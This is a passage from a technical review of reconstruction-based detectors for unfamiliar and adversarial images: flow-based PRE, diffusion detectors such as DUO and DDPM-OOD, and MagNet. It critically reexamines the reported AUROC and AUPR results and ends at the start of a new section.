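PRE needs neither a classifier nor labels. Its closest competitor on CIFAR-10 was feature squeezing, which compares a classifier's output for an image with its output for a smoothed copy. Feature squeezing averaged 89.5% on CIFAR-10 but only 42.6% on TinyImageNet. Osada and colleagues attribute the decline of the classifier-based methods to the classifier, which correctly classified about 96% of CIFAR-10 images but only 66% of TinyImageNet images.

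The comparison leaves out autoencoders that use their latent code for detection, such as Denouden and colleagues' version with Mahalanobis distance. The researchers say they didn't build PRE on a VAE because its reconstructions are blurry even for normal images, and its codes are only roughly Gaussian, so their length is a poor measure of typicality. But the only autoencoder they tested had no latent penalty, so the results can't show whether such a penalty works better with a flow than with an autoencoder.

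### Where the penalty matters

On CIFAR-10 the penalty adds only 1.4 points to the average. The largest gain is on the stronger PGD attack, whose latent codes are far too long.

On TinyImageNet, the penalty added 17.5 points, mostly on the unfamiliar photographs. It raised the reconstruction error's AUROC on CelebA from 46.7%, slightly worse than guessing, to 95.6%, and added 37 or 38 points on each of the three kinds of LSUN scene.

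A very small shift was enough. The median CelebA face had a code of length 116.81 in the TinyImageNet flow, where the expected length is 110.85. With λ = 100, the shift is

100 × ( (116.81 − 110.85) / 110.85 )² ≈ 0.29

A normal code one standard deviation too long would move by only 0.004.

But the typicality test uses the same information and reached 97.5% on CelebA without reconstruction. It also did slightly better than PRE on average over the four sets of photographs. So there is no sign that reconstruction helps detect unfamiliar photographs when TinyImageNet is the normal data.

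The better argument for PRE is that it combines two scores with different weaknesses. In the 21 tests on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, it was never more than two points below the better of the typicality test and the unpenalized error, although which of them was better varied by test. A weighted sum of the two might do as well, but the researchers did not try one.

They also don't explain why the unpenalized error separates faces from CIFAR-10 but not from TinyImageNet. Their theory is that the error grows off the data manifold, and faces should be off both datasets' manifolds.

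### Why the length of the code misses the CW attack

The penalty does not help detect CW attacks at confidence 0, because the attacked codes have almost normal lengths. It lowers AUROC by about one point on CIFAR-10 and leaves it unchanged on TinyImageNet.

Osada and colleagues split each CIFAR-10 code in two and found that one part was too long and the other too short, so the differences cancelled out in the total length. The split follows the structure of Glow, which sets aside half of its remaining numbers at each of three stages and keeps processing the rest. Of the 3,072 numbers in a code, 2,688 are set aside and 384 remain at the end.

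This explains why the typicality test fails. The researchers think it also explains why the unpenalized error succeeds, since that error depends on the whole code, but that doesn't follow from the split. They show histograms of the two lengths, but they don't show that the images with the most unusual parts also have the largest reconstruction errors. They also don't report how well the two lengths would detect the attack on their own.

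### On large images the penalty hardly matters

On ILSVRC2012, Osada and colleagues report an average AUROC of 95.6% without the penalty and 95.9% with it. The largest gain among the seven anomaly sets was 0.8 points, on CW at confidence 10.

The formula could be one reason, because the penalty divides a code's excess length by √d before squaring it, while the normal spread of lengths stays at about 0.7 whatever the image size. In the CIFAR-10 flow, a code that is 8.44 too long, like that of the median PGD image, moves by 1.16. In the ILSVRC2012 flow, where √d is about 388, the same excess moves a code by only 0.05, even with λ twice as large.

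This explanation seems incomplete, because it implies that a larger λ should help, but raising λ from 100 to 1,000 lowered AUROC on CelebA from 94.9% to 88.9%. The researchers note that normal ILSVRC2012 codes tend to be slightly longer than expected, so a strong penalty probably moves many normal images as well.

The ILSVRC2012 results show that PRE still works on larger images. They don't show that it works better than a simpler method, because they include none of the nine competitors.

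### Choosing λ on the test data

Osada and colleagues chose λ after comparing six values on CelebA faces and the weaker PGD attack:

| λ | CIFAR-10: CelebA | CIFAR-10: PGD | TinyImageNet: CelebA | TinyImageNet: PGD | ILSVRC2012: CelebA | ILSVRC2012: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.5% | 91.7% | 46.7% | 92.9% | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 93.4% | 93.0% | 80.0% | 94.1% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| 50 | 93.6% | 92.2% | 93.1% | 95.1% | 94.6% | 93.9% |
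| 100 | 93.6% | 92.1% | 95.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| 500 | 91.9% | 89.2% | 98.4% | 92.5% | 93.0% | 92.4% |
| 1,000 | 90.8% | 85.1% | 98.3% | 90.8% | 88.9% | 89.3% |

The results at the chosen values of λ (50 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for the other two datasets) are identical to the main results, so the researchers apparently tuned λ on the test images. This gives PRE an advantage it would not have if its designer had no examples of anomalies.

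The advantage is probably small. Using 50 or 100 for all three datasets would have changed none of these figures by more than 2.5 points, and most of the other anomaly sets were not used to make the choice. Finding that range is the greater difficulty. Using 10 would have lowered the result by more than 15 points on faces with TinyImageNet as the normal data, and using 1,000 would have lowered it by about seven points on PGD with CIFAR-10.

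### Figures that cannot both be right

The researchers also report AUPR for every test. When a test has equal numbers of normal and anomalous images, AUROC limits the values that AUPR can take, whichever class is positive. For a given AUROC, written A, AUPR is highest when a share A of the anomalies scores above all the normal images and the rest score below them all. This gives a maximum of

1 + ln( (1 + A) / 2 )

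With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the autoencoder has an AUROC of 7.8% on LSUN towers, so its AUPR can't be above 38.2%, but the reported AUPR is 66.4%. A likelihood score that corrects for how well an image compresses has the same problem on these images. Its AUROC is 5.0%, which allows an AUPR of at most 35.6%, but the reported AUPR is 58.8%.

A misplaced decimal point could explain both, if the intended AUROC values were 78.3% and 50.3%. The autoencoder's average on CIFAR-10 would then be 72.6% instead of 66.2%, still far below PRE's.

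A more serious conflict affects PRE's most impressive result. With TinyImageNet as the normal data and CelebA as the anomalies, the reported AUROC is 95.6% and the reported AUPR is 70.6%. AUPR is close to its lowest possible value when a small share m = 1 − A of the normal images scores above every anomaly and the rest score below them all:

1 − m · ln( (1 + m) / m )

Here m is 4.4%, so AUPR should be at least about 86%. The AUPR figures for bedrooms and living rooms are also two or three points too low for their AUROCs.

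The AUROC of 95.6% is more believable than the AUPR of 70.6%, because it fits the steady rise with λ in the table above and code length alone gives 97.5%. The AUPR would be possible at λ = 10, so the two figures may come from different settings. The preprint and the published version have the same conflict.

Where the two measures are compatible, AUPR reveals something that AUROC hides. On raw noise with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the unpenalized error has an AUROC of 97.5% and an AUPR of 90.8%, which is almost the lowest value possible. If anomalies are the positive class, about 26 of the 1,024 normal images must have larger errors than nearly all the noise. (The researchers do not say which class is positive. If it is the normal images, a similar number of noise images must have smaller errors than nearly all the normal ones.)

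The penalty fixes this for raw noise, whose codes are extremely atypical. But on ILSVRC2012, PRE has almost the same pattern for very smooth noise, with an AUROC of 97.7% and an AUPR of 91.5%. Behrmann and colleagues found that a flow's inverse can explode even within its training distribution, which could give a few normal images enormous errors. A threshold high enough to remove such false alarms would also miss most of the anomalies.

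### The attack results look too good

On CIFAR-10, the unpenalized error detects CW at confidence 0 better than it detects any other attack. This CW attack makes the smallest change it can, so according to the manifold explanation it should be among the hardest to detect.

The TinyImageNet result is stranger. The classifier misclassified 34% of the test images before any attack, and Osada and colleagues picked the images to attack at random. For an image that is already misclassified, the smallest change that produces a wrong label is zero, so about a third of the "attacked" images should have been practically identical to normal ones.

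A detector can only guess on those images. Even if it caught all the others, its AUROC would be about

0.66 + 0.34 × 0.5 = 83%

Both PRE and the unpenalized error reached 92.4% on this test, and none of the nine competitors scored above 69.1%. ILSVRC2012 has the same problem. Its classifier misclassified about 32% of the images, and the AUROC was 94.6%.

This argument assumes that the attack started from the true labels. If it had instead pushed misclassified images away from the classifier's wrong answers, it would have changed them all. Some would then probably have landed on the right answer, but the classifier got none of the attacked images right. Misclassified images might also have larger flow errors than other normal images. But even if the detector caught every image that the attack changed, the misclassified images would need an AUROC of about 77% against normal images in general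 to explain the TinyImageNet result.

Another possibility is that the flow responds to how the attacked images were stored. In an ordinary image file, brightness levels are 1/255 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The PGD limits were multiples of 1/256, so a pixel changed by the full amount falls between two levels unless the program rounds it afterwards, and the description of the attacks doesn't mention rounding. The unpenalized score consists entirely of small numerical errors, so it could be unusually sensitive to this difference.

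The TinyImageNet results fit this suspicion. The unpenalized error scored 92% to 99% on attacks and noise, which a program generates as unrounded numbers, but only 47% to 62% on photographs, which normally come from image files. The CIFAR-10 results fit less well, because photographs scored about as high as attacks. Two simple checks would help settle the matter: rounding the attacked images to the 256 levels, and running normal images through the attack program with the attack switched off.

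### What the tests left out

None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector or to produce images on the data manifold. Osada and colleagues acknowledge that PRE would have difficulty detecting an image that lies on the manifold and has a typical latent code, and that an adaptive attack might be able to produce one. They add that PRE could have the same difficulty with out-of-distribution images that nobody has manipulated.

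The unfamiliar images did not include SVHN house numbers or CIFAR-100. TinyImageNet is the closest substitute for CIFAR-100, since it also shows animals and vehicles. PRE reached 95.7% on it, but the researchers had to shrink those images to half their width, which may have made them easier to detect. The averages also weight similar images heavily, because three of the anomaly sets are scenes from LSUN.

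Behrmann and colleagues' results give some independent support for the unpenalized error on unfamiliar images. In the Glow network they tested, the error was infinite on 38.9% of TinyImageNet images. This would give an AUROC of at least 69% against CIFAR-10, even if the error were no better than guessing on the remaining images. They did not test images made to fool a classifier, so their results can't resolve the doubts about the attacks.

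In 2024, the same lead author, Osada, and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons on CIFAR-10. Their results for the typicality test were almost the same, such as an AUROC of 84.6% on TinyImageNet compared with 84.2% before. The largest difference on the photographs was on CelebA, where AUROC rose from 84.9% to 89.5%.

The likelihood score that corrects for compression was much less stable. Between the two studies, it fell from 82.0% to 36.0% on TinyImageNet and from 87.8% to 36.1% on living rooms. The studies used different compression methods (PNG and JPEG2000), which may explain the change. PRE's lead over this score therefore depends heavily on the version used.

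The 2024 study compares its method, which combines code density with image complexity, against five others, but not against PRE. On the five sets of photographs that both studies used, its method averaged 87.3% with Glow and 94.7% with a Residual Flow, while PRE averaged 96.0%. This comparison is only rough because the networks and test samples differed.

No other group seems to have published a replication of PRE. The appendix to the paper by Osada and colleagues refers to experimental code, but the conference page links only to the paper, its supplement and the preprint. Without the code or the attacked images, it is hard for anyone else to find out why the detector did so well on images that the attack should have left unchanged.

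## Do diffusion models make reconstruction error more reliable?

Diffusion models make reconstruction error easier to tune, but the error is still lower for simple images. A model trained on CIFAR-10 reconstructs SVHN house numbers with lower pixel error than it does CIFAR-10 images. Diffusion-based detectors separate these two datasets well when they measure something other than pixel differences, such as the features of a second network or how the model's own features change when the image is slightly altered.

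### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove random noise from images. Its designer makes training examples by mixing an image x with Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √āₜ · x + √(1 − āₜ) · ε

As the noise level t rises, usually from 0 to 1,000, āₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The image xₜ is slightly grainy at low noise levels and becomes pure static at the highest. To score a new image, a detector adds noise to it, has the model remove the noise, and measures the distance between the result and the original.

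The model can remove the noise in one step or in many. A single step produces roughly the average of all the clean images that could have led to the noisy image xₜ, which is blurry when there is a lot of noise. Many small steps produce a sharp image, but its details may differ from the original's and change from one attempt to the next.

In a diffusion model, the noise level takes the place of the autoencoder's bottleneck. Adding a little noise leaves most of the image intact, so the model can reconstruct unfamiliar images too, while adding a lot destroys the image and the model generates a new one. An autoencoder's code size is fixed before training, but one diffusion model works at every noise level.

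*Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses many noise levels instead of one. Its detector, DDPM-OOD, reconstructs each image from 100 noise levels and measures the error of each reconstruction with both mean squared pixel error and LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares the two images' features in a separate image classifier. The detector standardizes each of the 200 measurements using its mean and standard deviation on normal images, then averages the results.

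With a model trained on house numbers, reconstructions of normal images still resembled the originals at noise levels of 500 to 600. Reconstructions of unfamiliar images began to drift from the originals after about 100 and barely resembled them by 400.

### What the noise fixes and what it doesn't

Graham and colleagues' results make it possible to separate the effect of the diffusion model from the effect of the perceptual distance. The table gives AUROC, with the normal dataset named first:

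| Score | Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | SVHN / CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 / CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, pixel error | 75.0% | 3.2% | 99.4% | 75.3% |
| Autoencoder, with Mahalanobis distance | 94.9% | 4.5% | 99.3% | 71.8% |
| Diffusion, noise level 250, pixel error | 91.8% | 37.8% | 90.4% | 60.2% |
| Diffusion, noise level 500, pixel error | 81.5% | 51.0% | 74.8% | 64.1% |
| Diffusion, 100 levels, pixel error | 92.4% | 40.2% | 97.3% | 70.3% |
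| Diffusion, 100 levels, LPIPS | 95.4% | 98.5% | 92.3% | 50.5% |
| Diffusion, 100 levels, both | 97.4% | 97.9% | 99.0% | 68.5% |

No single noise level works well for every pair of datasets. Raising the level from 250 to 500 improves detection of SVHN images by a model trained on CIFAR-10, but worsens detection when the datasets are swapped. Averaging over 100 levels removes the need to choose one, but with pixel error the CIFAR-10 model still tends to give SVHN images lower errors than CIFAR-10 images, and AUROC is 40.2%. Replacing pixel error with LPIPS raises it to 98.5%.

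Much of the improvement therefore comes from the second network, which was trained on many photographs that the detector never saw. Neither distance is reliable on its own, since LPIPS does worse than pixel error on two of the four pairs. The comparison also doesn't test the ordinary autoencoder with the perceptual distance, so we can't tell how much of the final result requires a diffusion model.

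Denouden and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance only on digits, which left open whether it helps on other images. The second row shows that it helps a great deal on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it barely changes the score, which still ranks images from the two datasets in almost entirely the wrong order.

In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found the same dependence with a different kind of damage. Their detector, LMD (Lift, Map, Detect), divides the image into an 8 × 8 checkerboard, blanks out half the squares and has the diffusion model fill them in. At each denoising step, the detector replaces the visible squares with the original ones, noised to the current level, so that the new squares have to fit their surroundings. It repeats this ten times, swapping the blank and visible squares each time, and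 takes the median distance between the results and the original.

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, LMD had an AUROC of 15.5% with pixel error and 99.2% with LPIPS. Features from SimCLRv2, a network trained mainly without labels, gave 97.0%, so the comparison network need not be an ordinary classifier. The masks matter less than the error measure, since adding and removing noise instead of masking gave 97.6% with LPIPS and ten reconstruction attempts.

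### Why easy images can still win

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, explain the reversed rankings by splitting the difference between the two groups' errors into two parts. Their argument concerns squared pixel error after one-step denoising. It compares the detector's denoiser, trained on normal images, with an imaginary one trained on the anomalies. Let

- N be the normal denoiser's average error on normal images,
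- A be the anomaly denoiser's average error on anomalies, and
- M be the average squared distance between the two denoisers' outputs when both receive the same noisy anomalies.

For ideal denoisers,

average error on anomalies − average error on normal images = (A − N) + M

The normal denoiser's error on an anomaly is the sum of the error the anomaly denoiser would make and the difference between the two denoisers' outputs. The anomaly denoiser's error averages to zero for any given noisy image, because its output is the mean of the anomalies that could have produced that image. The cross term therefore vanishes when the sum is squared and averaged, leaving A + M.

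M can't be negative, so unfamiliarity can only raise the error on anomalies, which helps detection. But A − N, the difference in how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise, can have either sign. Suppose N is 10, A is 4 and M is 3. The anomalies then have an average error of 7, which is higher than the 4 a specialist would get but still lower than the 10 for normal images.

Javid and colleagues estimated the terms by training a real denoiser on SVHN. With either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the normal data, SVHN was so much easier to denoise that M offset only 18% to 51% of SVHN's advantage, depending on the noise level. The estimated terms added up to within 8.3% of the measured gap, so the explanation fits trained networks fairly well.

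This corrects an argument in *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which states that anomalies are guaranteed a larger denoising error on average. The paper's inequality compares two denoisers on the same anomalies (7 against 4 in the example), whereas a detector has to compare anomalies with normal images (7 against 10). In the paper's own experiments, denoising error averaged an AUROC of only 65.2% over twelve dataset pairs.

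### An anomaly halfway between two normal groups

Factors other than complexity can also reverse the ranking. Javid and colleagues analyse normal images that lie on two parallel sheets, with the anomalies on a third sheet halfway between them. Only the direction perpendicular to the sheets matters, so the problem reduces to a line with normal points at −1 and 1 and anomalies at 0.

Suppose the detector adds noise with standard deviation σ and the point lands at y. The best guess of the original position, for a denoiser that knows only the normal points, is tanh(y/σ²). This is close to 0 when y is near the middle and close to −1 or 1 when y is far to one side. The denoiser's uncertainty is the variance of the two possible answers, 1 − tanh²(y/σ²). Averaging over the noise gives:

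| Noise σ | Squared error, normal | Squared error, anomaly | Uncertainty, normal | Uncertainty, anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

With little noise, the denoiser usually recovers the correct normal point, and the anomaly has the larger error. With more noise, it can't distinguish the two normal points, so its output falls near the middle, where the anomaly is. The anomaly then has the smaller error, but its uncertainty is still higher than a normal point's. Javid and colleagues prove that this difference in uncertainty exists at every noise level between the extremes, although it shrinks when the noise is heavy.

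The uncertainty can also miss anomalies. An anomaly at 5 would produce a confident guess of about 1, so its uncertainty would be close to zero while its squared error would be about 16. This example supports using both quantities rather than replacing one with the other.

### Measuring how the model reacts to small changes

A detector can measure this uncertainty without knowing where the normal groups are. In the example, the uncertainty equals σ² times the slope of the denoiser's output, so the detector can nudge the noisy input and measure how far the output moves. For images, the same relation links the denoiser's response in every direction to the covariance of the possible clean images.

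EigenScore finds the few directions in which the output responds most strongly and adds up the uncertainty in them. Shoushtari and colleagues use only a few because heavy noise makes the uncertainty similar in all directions, so the rest add little useful information.

DUO measures the response at a layer inside the network instead of at the output. If φ is the list of features at that layer and v is a random direction of length 1, the response is

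r = ( φ(xₜ + δv) − φ(xₜ − δv) ) / 2δ

with δ = 0.1. DUO repeats this for 32 directions and sums the three largest eigenvalues of the responses' covariance matrix, which measure the strongest patterns among them. It does this at three noise levels, and adds the ordinary denoising error from five noise levels:

score = γ · error + (1 − γ) · sensitivity

Both terms are measured in standard deviations from their average on normal images. Javid and colleagues choose the layer and γ without real anomalies, using rotated and flipped normal images as stand-ins. They pick the layer whose sensitivity best separates the originals from the altered copies. The error has a weight of 0.21 for CIFAR-10 and 0.51 for CelebA.

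They look inside the network because later layers may cancel a response before it reaches the output. They prove that this can happen in the two-sheet model, but not that it happens in a trained network. The measurements are more persuasive, since middle layers generally did better than both the earliest layers and the output.

Like a latent-space penalty, feature sensitivity uses information that the difference between image and reconstruction discards. A penalty such as Mahalanobis distance depends on where the code lies, while sensitivity depends on how fast the features change around that point, so each can miss anomalies that the other detects. In one of Javid and colleagues' constructed examples, normal and anomalous inputs have identically distributed features, but the features change twice as fast for the anomalies, so only sensitivity separates them. In the linear autoencoder that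 rebuilt (6, 8) perfectly, however, the code changes at the same rate everywhere, so sensitivity would miss a point that latent distance detects easily.

Javid and colleagues did not test a latent distance on the features that DUO uses, so it is unclear whether such a distance or DUO works better in the same network.

### Following the path to noise

Other detectors do not reconstruct the image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) introduced DiffPath, which follows an image as the model turns it into noise along a deterministic path. At each step, the size of the model's noise estimate measures how fast the image is moving, and the change in that estimate from one step to the next measures how sharply the path bends. Like the method of Morningstar and colleagues, DiffPath learns which values are common among normal images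 and flags images with rare ones.

One diffusion model can work for many normal datasets, because only the list of common values has to change. With a model trained on ImageNet, the bending of the path separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 96.5%, while the likelihood under a model trained on CIFAR-10 itself gave an AUROC of 9.1%.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025) combine speed and bending over just five steps. They tested the method on six collections of medical images, including blood cells, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Near-OOD images came from classes left out of the normal data, such as diseased patients, and far-OOD images came from the other collections.

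| Detector | Near-OOD, average AUROC | Far-OOD, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion reconstruction, pixel error and LPIPS | 75.8% | 77.4% |
| Path, model retrained for each collection | 77.8% | 98.3% |
| Path, model pre-trained on one large medical collection | 83.3% | 93.7% |

The path method took 55 milliseconds per image, compared with 940 for reconstruction. But using one model for everything has limits. On blood cells, a model trained on ImageNet reached only 59.7%, while one trained on images of tissue reached 89.6%. Training on all the colour collections at once gave 77.5%, so more varied data was still less effective than tissue images.

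Graham and colleagues' medical results look much better, with DDPM-OOD never below 99.3%. But their task was to tell apart six types of scan, such as hand X-rays and head CTs, which is much easier than noticing a disease. A plain autoencoder already reached 89.5% or more on all six at the smaller of two image sizes.

### Results on twelve dataset pairs

Javid and colleagues compare the main detectors on every pairing of four datasets. The two columns in the middle of the table give the parts of DUO's score on their own:

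| Normal | Anomalous | DDPM-OOD | DiffPath | EigenScore | DUO, error only | DUO, sensitivity only | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 100% | 96.5% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 100% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 92.8% | 100% | 94.4% | 99.3% | 97.8% | 100% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 99.2% | 96.4% | 88.8% | 55.8% | 99.7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 61.8% | 55.4% | 88.0% | 60.1% | 86.1% | 87.6% |
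| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.4% | 72.9% | 81.0% | 14.8% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 64.2% | 88.5% | 87.3% | 82.7% | 80.0% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 46.2% | 47.5% | 64.2% | 52.4% | 63.3% | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 49.6% | 88.7% | 42.7% | 69.7% | 50.1% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 87.0% | 72.4% | 66.1% | 12.2% | 89.9% | 83.9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 91.9% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 86.1% | 99.5% |
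| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 97.2% | 94.1% | 98.2% | 99.4% | 86.6% | 99.4% |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.6% | 32.8% | 99.4% | 100% | 90.0% | 99.6% |
| **Average** | | 81.7% | 78.4% | 83.8% | 70.4% | 85.6% | 89.7% |

Sensitivity contributes most to detection when the anomalies are simple, and reconstruction error contributes most when SVHN is the normal data. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and SVHN as the anomalies, DUO, which combines the two, scores six points below sensitivity alone because the SVHN images usually have lower errors than the CIFAR-100 images. DUO's weight was set using rotated images, which didn't reveal this problem because their errors were slightly higher on average than those of the originals.

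DUO's worst result is 54.4% on CIFAR-100 against CelebA. Javid and colleagues raised it to 76.9% by choosing the layer and noise levels using other CelebA images, so the network contains useful information that choosing them with rotated images had missed. DiffPath's 88.7% on this pair is less impressive than it looks, because the diffusion model in this benchmark was trained on CelebA, the same dataset the anomalies came from.

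Several of the competitors do worse here than in other papers:

- Liu and colleagues reported 99.2% for LMD on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The benchmark gives it 82.1% on that pair and 77.1% on average. A different diffusion model may be the reason.
- The method of Morningstar and colleagues, which combines several statistics from a flow, gets 75.2% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Graham and colleagues got 96.4% from it. On the six pairs that both papers cover, it averages 75.2% in the benchmark and 89.0% in Graham and colleagues' tests. DUO averages 97.5% on those pairs, so it keeps its lead, but a smaller one.
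- Shoushtari and colleagues reported an average of 86.9% for EigenScore, against 83.8% here. Most of the difference comes from CIFAR-100 against CelebA. They had tuned the method on a validation set, and none of the fixed settings in their own comparisons averaged more than 84.0%.

### Near-OOD images, larger images and running time

The near-OOD benchmark adds TinyImageNet to the two CIFAR datasets. DUO averages 83.5% over four pairs, compared with 79.4% for EigenScore in Javid and colleagues' tests. But Shoushtari and colleagues reported 84.9% for EigenScore on the same four pairs, so it isn't clear that DUO is better at near-OOD detection. Each test used only 500 normal and 500 anomalous images, so small differences on single pairs are unreliable.

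DiffPath's results show that a near-OOD average can be misleading. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it scores 99.3% on TinyImageNet but 55.4% on CIFAR-100, although both contain everyday animals and objects. As in the tests of PRE, shrinking the TinyImageNet pictures may have made them easier to detect.

DUO's lead is wider on larger images. It scored 99.9% on both animal faces and microscope images when the normal data were 256 × 256 photographs of human faces. GEPC, a 2026 detector that checks whether the denoiser treats transformed copies of an image consistently, had the best average among the competitors, at 82.6%. When the normal data were ImageNet images at 64 × 64 pixels, DUO scored 95.2% on SVHN and 81.3% on textures. DDPM-OOD scored 20.8% on SVHN in that test even though its usual score includes LPIPS, so a perceptual distance evidently doesn't guarantee the right ranking when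 the normal images are very varied.

Running time used to be a serious objection to diffusion-based detectors, and for the newer ones it mostly isn't. Javid and colleagues timed single images on one data-centre graphics processor:

| Detector | Network evaluations | Seconds per image | Average AUROC, twelve pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | 10,000 | 190.85 | 77.1% |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 | 83.8% |
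| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 3.62 | 81.7% |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.29 | 78.4% |
| DUO | 197 | 0.28 | 89.7% |
| GEPC | 16 | 0.15 | 78.4% |

DUO needs far more evaluations than DiffPath but takes about as long, because it can run them in parallel while DiffPath must take its steps in order. The table shows a light version of DDPM-OOD. Graham and colleagues' full method needs 5,050 evaluations, but cutting that to 637 lowered AUROC by only about 1.5 points on average.

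These results are all for unfamiliar images. Javid and colleagues, Graham and colleagues, and Abdi and colleagues did not test adversarial examples. Faint attacks would probably be hard to catch, as they are for an autoencoder, because an attacked photograph should be about as easy to denoise as the original, and the mismatch should be tiny.

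## Can reconstruction error catch adversarial images when the attacker ignores the detector?

Pixel reconstruction error catches attacks that change an image a lot, but it misses most faint ones. Detectors that do better on faint attacks usually also check whether the classifier's output changes after an autoencoder reconstructs the image. In the tests below, the attacker knows the classifier but ignores the detector.

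### MagNet's detectors and reformer

Meng and Chen's MagNet, the founding design, combines two kinds of detector with a "reformer". The first kind flags images with a high reconstruction error. For MNIST, MagNet used two of these, one based on the L1 norm (the sum of absolute differences) and the other on the L2 norm, which gives more weight to large changes in a few pixels. The second kind runs the classifier on both the image and its reconstruction, and flags the image if the two sets of class probabilities differ too much.

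An image that passes every detector goes to the reformer, an autoencoder that reconstructs it and may remove a small adversarial perturbation. The classifier then labels the reconstruction instead of the original.

On MNIST, Meng and Chen let each error detector reject at most 0.1% of normal validation images. On CIFAR-10, they used one L1 error detector limited to 0.5% and two prediction detectors limited to 1% each. MagNet lowered the classifier's accuracy on normal images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. The three CIFAR-10 detectors should together reject no more than 2.5% of normal images, so at least a third of the 3.8-point loss probably comes from the classifier labelling rebuilt images instead of the originals.

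The CIFAR-10 autoencoder has no bottleneck, since its inner layers hold as many numbers as the image. Meng and Chen trained it as a denoising autoencoder, which discourages it from simply copying its input.

### What MagNet's accuracy figures measure

Meng and Chen count an attacked image as correctly handled if a detector rejects it or if the classifier labels its rebuilt version correctly. Suppose the detectors reject 20% of attacked images and the classifier correctly labels the rebuilt versions of 90% of the rest. The reported accuracy would be 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 92%, even though the detectors missed 80% of the attacks.

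The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Attack | Accuracy without MagNet | Accuracy with MagNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.025 | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| Iterative L∞, ε = 0.010 | 28.6% | 96.0% |
| Iterative L∞, ε = 0.025 | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| Iterative L2, ε = 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| Iterative L2, ε = 0.50 | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepFool | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| CW, L2 | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| CW, L∞ | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| CW, L0 | 0.0% | 77.5% |

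Several of these figures are higher than the 86.8% on normal images, which is possible because rejecting an image counts as a success if it was attacked and a mistake if it was normal. On MNIST, MagNet scored above 99% on nine of ten attacks and 92.0% on the L0 version of CW. Some of those attacks did little damage, however. The classifier was still 96.8% accurate against the weakest one without any defence.

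MagNet did better against the stronger iterative L2 attack than against the weaker one. To explain this, Meng and Chen raised the CW attack's confidence setting from 0 to 100. At low confidence, the change to the image is small and the reformer usually removes it. At high confidence, the reformer fails, but the change is large enough for the detectors to catch. In between, the reformer starts to fail before the detectors catch enough images, so accuracy dipped, but it stayed above 80%.

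They also ran one test with the detectors removed, using CW images at confidence 0 that they had made against a different autoencoder. The reformer alone gave correct labels for more than 90% of them. The 93.7% for CW therefore probably owes more to the reformer than to the detectors. (The reformer failed almost completely when the attack targeted the same autoencoder.)

### The detectors without the reformer

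*Feature Squeezing* (2017) tested MagNet's detectors on their own. The detectors caught 91.8% of attacked MNIST images but only 50.4% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, with false-alarm rates of 0.40% and 1.28%.

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, also left out the prediction detectors, so their results are for L1 reconstruction error alone. They used two autoencoders and only counted attacks that had fooled the classifier:

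| Normal images | Attacked images caught, average | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.7% | 0.2% |
| SVHN | 40.4% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.1% | 0.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 1.2% | 0.9% |

Even the 10.1% average on CIFAR-10 overstates how well the detector works. Nearly all of it comes from DeepFool, the L∞ version of CW and the strongest FGSM attack. For 14 of the 18 attacks, the detector flagged a smaller share of the attacked images than of the normal ones. Similarly, Osada and colleagues found that a plain autoencoder did no better than guessing on the faintest attacks.

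Aldahdooh and colleagues aimed for 5% false alarms on CIFAR-10 but got 0.8%, so their threshold was stricter than intended. A looser threshold would have caught more attacks, but the detection rates for those 14 attacks are no evidence that the score separates them from normal images at all.

The detection rate can rise sharply as the attack gets larger. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 3% of FGSM images when each pixel value changed by 16 levels out of 255, and all of them at 32 levels. FGSM changes every pixel value by about the same amount, so it probably raises the reconstruction error of every image by a similar amount and pushes most of them over the threshold at about the same attack size.

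Detection also depends on the normal images. The detector caught 65.7% of PGD attacks at 8 levels on SVHN, but only 0.6% on CIFAR-10. SVHN's smooth images of house numbers have low reconstruction error when unaltered, so the noise from an attack probably stands out more.

### Why comparing predictions can work when pixel error fails

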